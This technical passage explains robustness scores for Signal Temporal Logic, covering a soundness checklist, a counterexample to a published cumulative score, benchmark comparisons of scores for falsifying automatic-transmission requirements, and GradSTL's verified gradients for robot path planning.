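*A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, 2026) gives a checklist for testing whether a score is sound. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who added total durations to STL.) The paper splits every score into a positive part, which is evidence that the formula is true, and a negative part, which is evidence that it is false. The score is the sum of the two.

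For an atomic predicate f ≥ 0, the positive part may be above zero only if f is, and the negative part may be below zero only if f is. The functions that combine evidence have to follow one of two rules:

- **Where all the evidence is necessary,** the result must be 0 if any input is 0. The minimum and the product of the inputs both meet this rule.
- **Where one piece of evidence is enough,** the result must be 0 if all inputs are 0. The maximum and the sum both meet this rule.

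For example, showing that an "and" formula is true takes evidence for both conditions, but evidence against either one shows that it is false. An "eventually" formula is true if its condition holds at any one moment, but showing that it is false takes evidence against every moment. "Not" swaps the positive and negative parts and reverses their signs.

The proof that these rules guarantee soundness is again by induction. If the positive part of "A and B" is above zero, neither input is 0, so A and B are both true by the induction hypothesis. If its negative part is below zero, at least one input isn't 0, so A or B is false. The other cases work the same way. The paper's abstract calls the conditions necessary, but the theorem shows only that they are sufficient.

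A sound score can still be useless. One score that Chen and colleagues tested combines all evidence by taking the minimum. It passes the checklist, but it returned 0 throughout the search they examined and never led to a violation.

The smooth maximum fails the checklist because it can give a violated predicate a positive part above zero. With γ = 0.1, for example, the smooth maximum of −0.05 and 0 is 0.047. The unsoundness comes from this overestimate, not from a smooth minimum that is too high, as Chen and colleagues claim. Their formula for the smooth minimum never gives a value above the true minimum.

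### A published score that fails the test

The checklist exposed a mistake in a cumulative score by Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues. That score adds up margins over time, so that a trace earns more for satisfying a condition longer. The counterexample by Chen and colleagues is a signal with three readings, 1, 3 and −5, and the formula

¬((x ≥ 0) U[0,2] (x ≥ 2))

At second 1 the signal is 3, and it was not negative before then. The "until" formula is therefore true and its negation is false, so a sound score for the negation can't be positive.

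To compute the evidence against "until", the cumulative score takes the lower of two negative parts at each moment and adds up the results:

| Second | x | Negative part of x ≥ 2 | Lowest negative part of x ≥ 0 so far | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 | −7 | −5 | −7 |

The sum is −8, which the negation turns into +8. The evidence for "until" is 1, from second 1, which the negation turns into −1. The false formula therefore has a total score of 7.

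The sum is the wrong function here. The 0 at second 1 means there is no evidence against "until" at that moment, and one successful moment is enough to make "until" true, so the combined evidence against it should be 0. Chen and colleagues propose taking the largest of the three numbers instead. That gives 0, so the negation scores −1, which has the correct sign.

### Which score finds violations fastest?

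Chen and colleagues compared several scores on nine automatic-transmission requirements, with ten trials of up to 300 simulations each. One of them, Sum-Min, uses sums where one piece of evidence is enough and minimums where all of it is necessary. Sum-Product uses products instead of minimums. The table shows the successful trials for four of the requirements, with the mean number of simulations in brackets:

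| Requirement | Standard | Sign only | Additive | Sum-Min | Sum-Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 8 (151.4) | 0 | 5 (156.2) | 9 (173.6) | 0 |
| First gear lasts at least 2.5 s | 10 (34.1) | 10 (8.1) | 10 (36.4) | 10 (9.7) | 10 (16.2) |
| Fourth gear lasts at least 2.5 s | 10 (84.9) | 10 (55) | 10 (69.5) | 10 (49.1) | 10 (84.7) |
| Engine speed and road speed | 10 (56) | 9 (87.7) | 10 (20.8) | 10 (55.2) | 8 (134.9) |

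The speed limit was the hardest of the nine to violate. The search never succeeded with the sign-only score, so the size of the margin helps there. By the paper's definitions, the standard, additive and Sum-Min scores all use the smallest margin for a satisfied "always" over a single predicate. The three scores are therefore equal for any run that stays below 120, and the search ends at the first run that doesn't. The differences between their 8, 5 and 9 successful trials can only be due to chance.

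Sum-Product probably failed because its numbers became too large. The product of 1,000 margins of 3 is about 10⁴⁷⁷, but a 64-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 10³⁰⁸. Chen and colleagues report that the product-based scores sometimes approached or exceeded the computer's limits. If a score is always at the limit, only its sign can guide the search.

On the requirement about first gear, the sign-only score was about four times as fast as the standard score. A gear is a whole number, so there is hardly any margin to measure. The additive score was fastest on the requirement about engine speed and road speed, where it can respond to both speeds at once. Over all nine requirements, Sum-Min succeeded in 89 of 90 trials and the standard score in 87, but no score was fastest on all of them.

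The standard score and Sum-Min needed the same number of simulations on four of the five other benchmarks. On the fifth, the standard score needed 352 and Sum-Min needed 365. The cumulative score found no violations, and its values stayed positive throughout.

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues had already found in 2020 that the ranking depends on both the system and the requirement. These are the successes in 20 attempts for some of their tests:

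| Requirement | Standard | Additive | Sign only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine reaches 2,000 rpm within 40 s | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| Car stays in each new gear for 1 s | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Signal converter, inputs up to ±0.35 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Signal converter, inputs up to ±0.45 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Artificial system with two inputs | 3 | 3 | 20 |

Both rows for the signal converter use the same system and the same requirement, that its three internal states stay between −1 and 1. Allowing slightly larger inputs moved the standard score from the worst of the three scores to the best.

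The artificial system is designed to mislead a search. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the requirement fails only if both are at least 0.9. Everywhere else the score is 2((u₁ + 1)² + (u₂ + 1)²), which is 4 when both inputs are 0 and about 13 when both are 0.8. A search that follows lower scores therefore moves away from the failures. The sign-only score gives no direction, so the search stays essentially random and eventually finds the failures.

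*Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification* (2020) combined three scores with four search methods and also found no single best choice, although scores with a magnitude usually did better than the sign alone. An engineer with a new system therefore has reason to try several scores, including the sign-only score to check that the others are helping.

### When derivatives are worth the cost

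A smooth score is useful only if the search uses its derivatives. Chen and colleagues tested a sound score that smooths the predicates but keeps the ordinary minimum and maximum. They searched with the Nelder-Mead method, which compares scores without computing derivatives. On all five benchmarks, the search needed exactly as many simulations with this score as with the standard one.

A search over inputs also needs the derivatives of the system itself, as in the methods of Yaghoubi and Fainekos and of Kötz and colleagues.

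Derivatives of the score are most valuable when there are many numbers to adjust. Chevallier and colleagues planned the path of a medical robot that has 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, give it to a patient in bed and return to its dock. The robot must spend five seconds at the cabinet and five at the bedside, obey a speed limit and avoid the furniture. Its path is 50 positions with two coordinates each, or 100 numbers. GradSTL computes how the score changes with each number, whereas a method without derivatives would have to find good changes by trial and error. The initial path ran in straight lines through the furniture, and after 500 rounds of adjustment it satisfied the formula.

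GradSTL also protects against programming mistakes. Chevallier and colleagues defined the logic, the smooth score and its derivative in the proof assistant Isabelle. They proved that the derivative is correct and used Isabelle to generate the program from the same definitions. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, can call this program while training a neural network.

The soundness theorem concerns the limit as γ approaches 0, but training needs a γ above 0, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the sign of the score during training.

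GradSTL also has a scale problem, because its rule for "always" compares margins with times. Suppose the gap is 1 metre at second 2, which violates requirement A by 4 metres. Even without smoothing, the rule replaces −4 with max(−2, −4) = −2, because only two seconds have passed since the start. If the only violation is at second 0, the score is 0, which does not show whether the path satisfies A. An engineer should therefore check the finished path with the true-or-false rules before relying on it.
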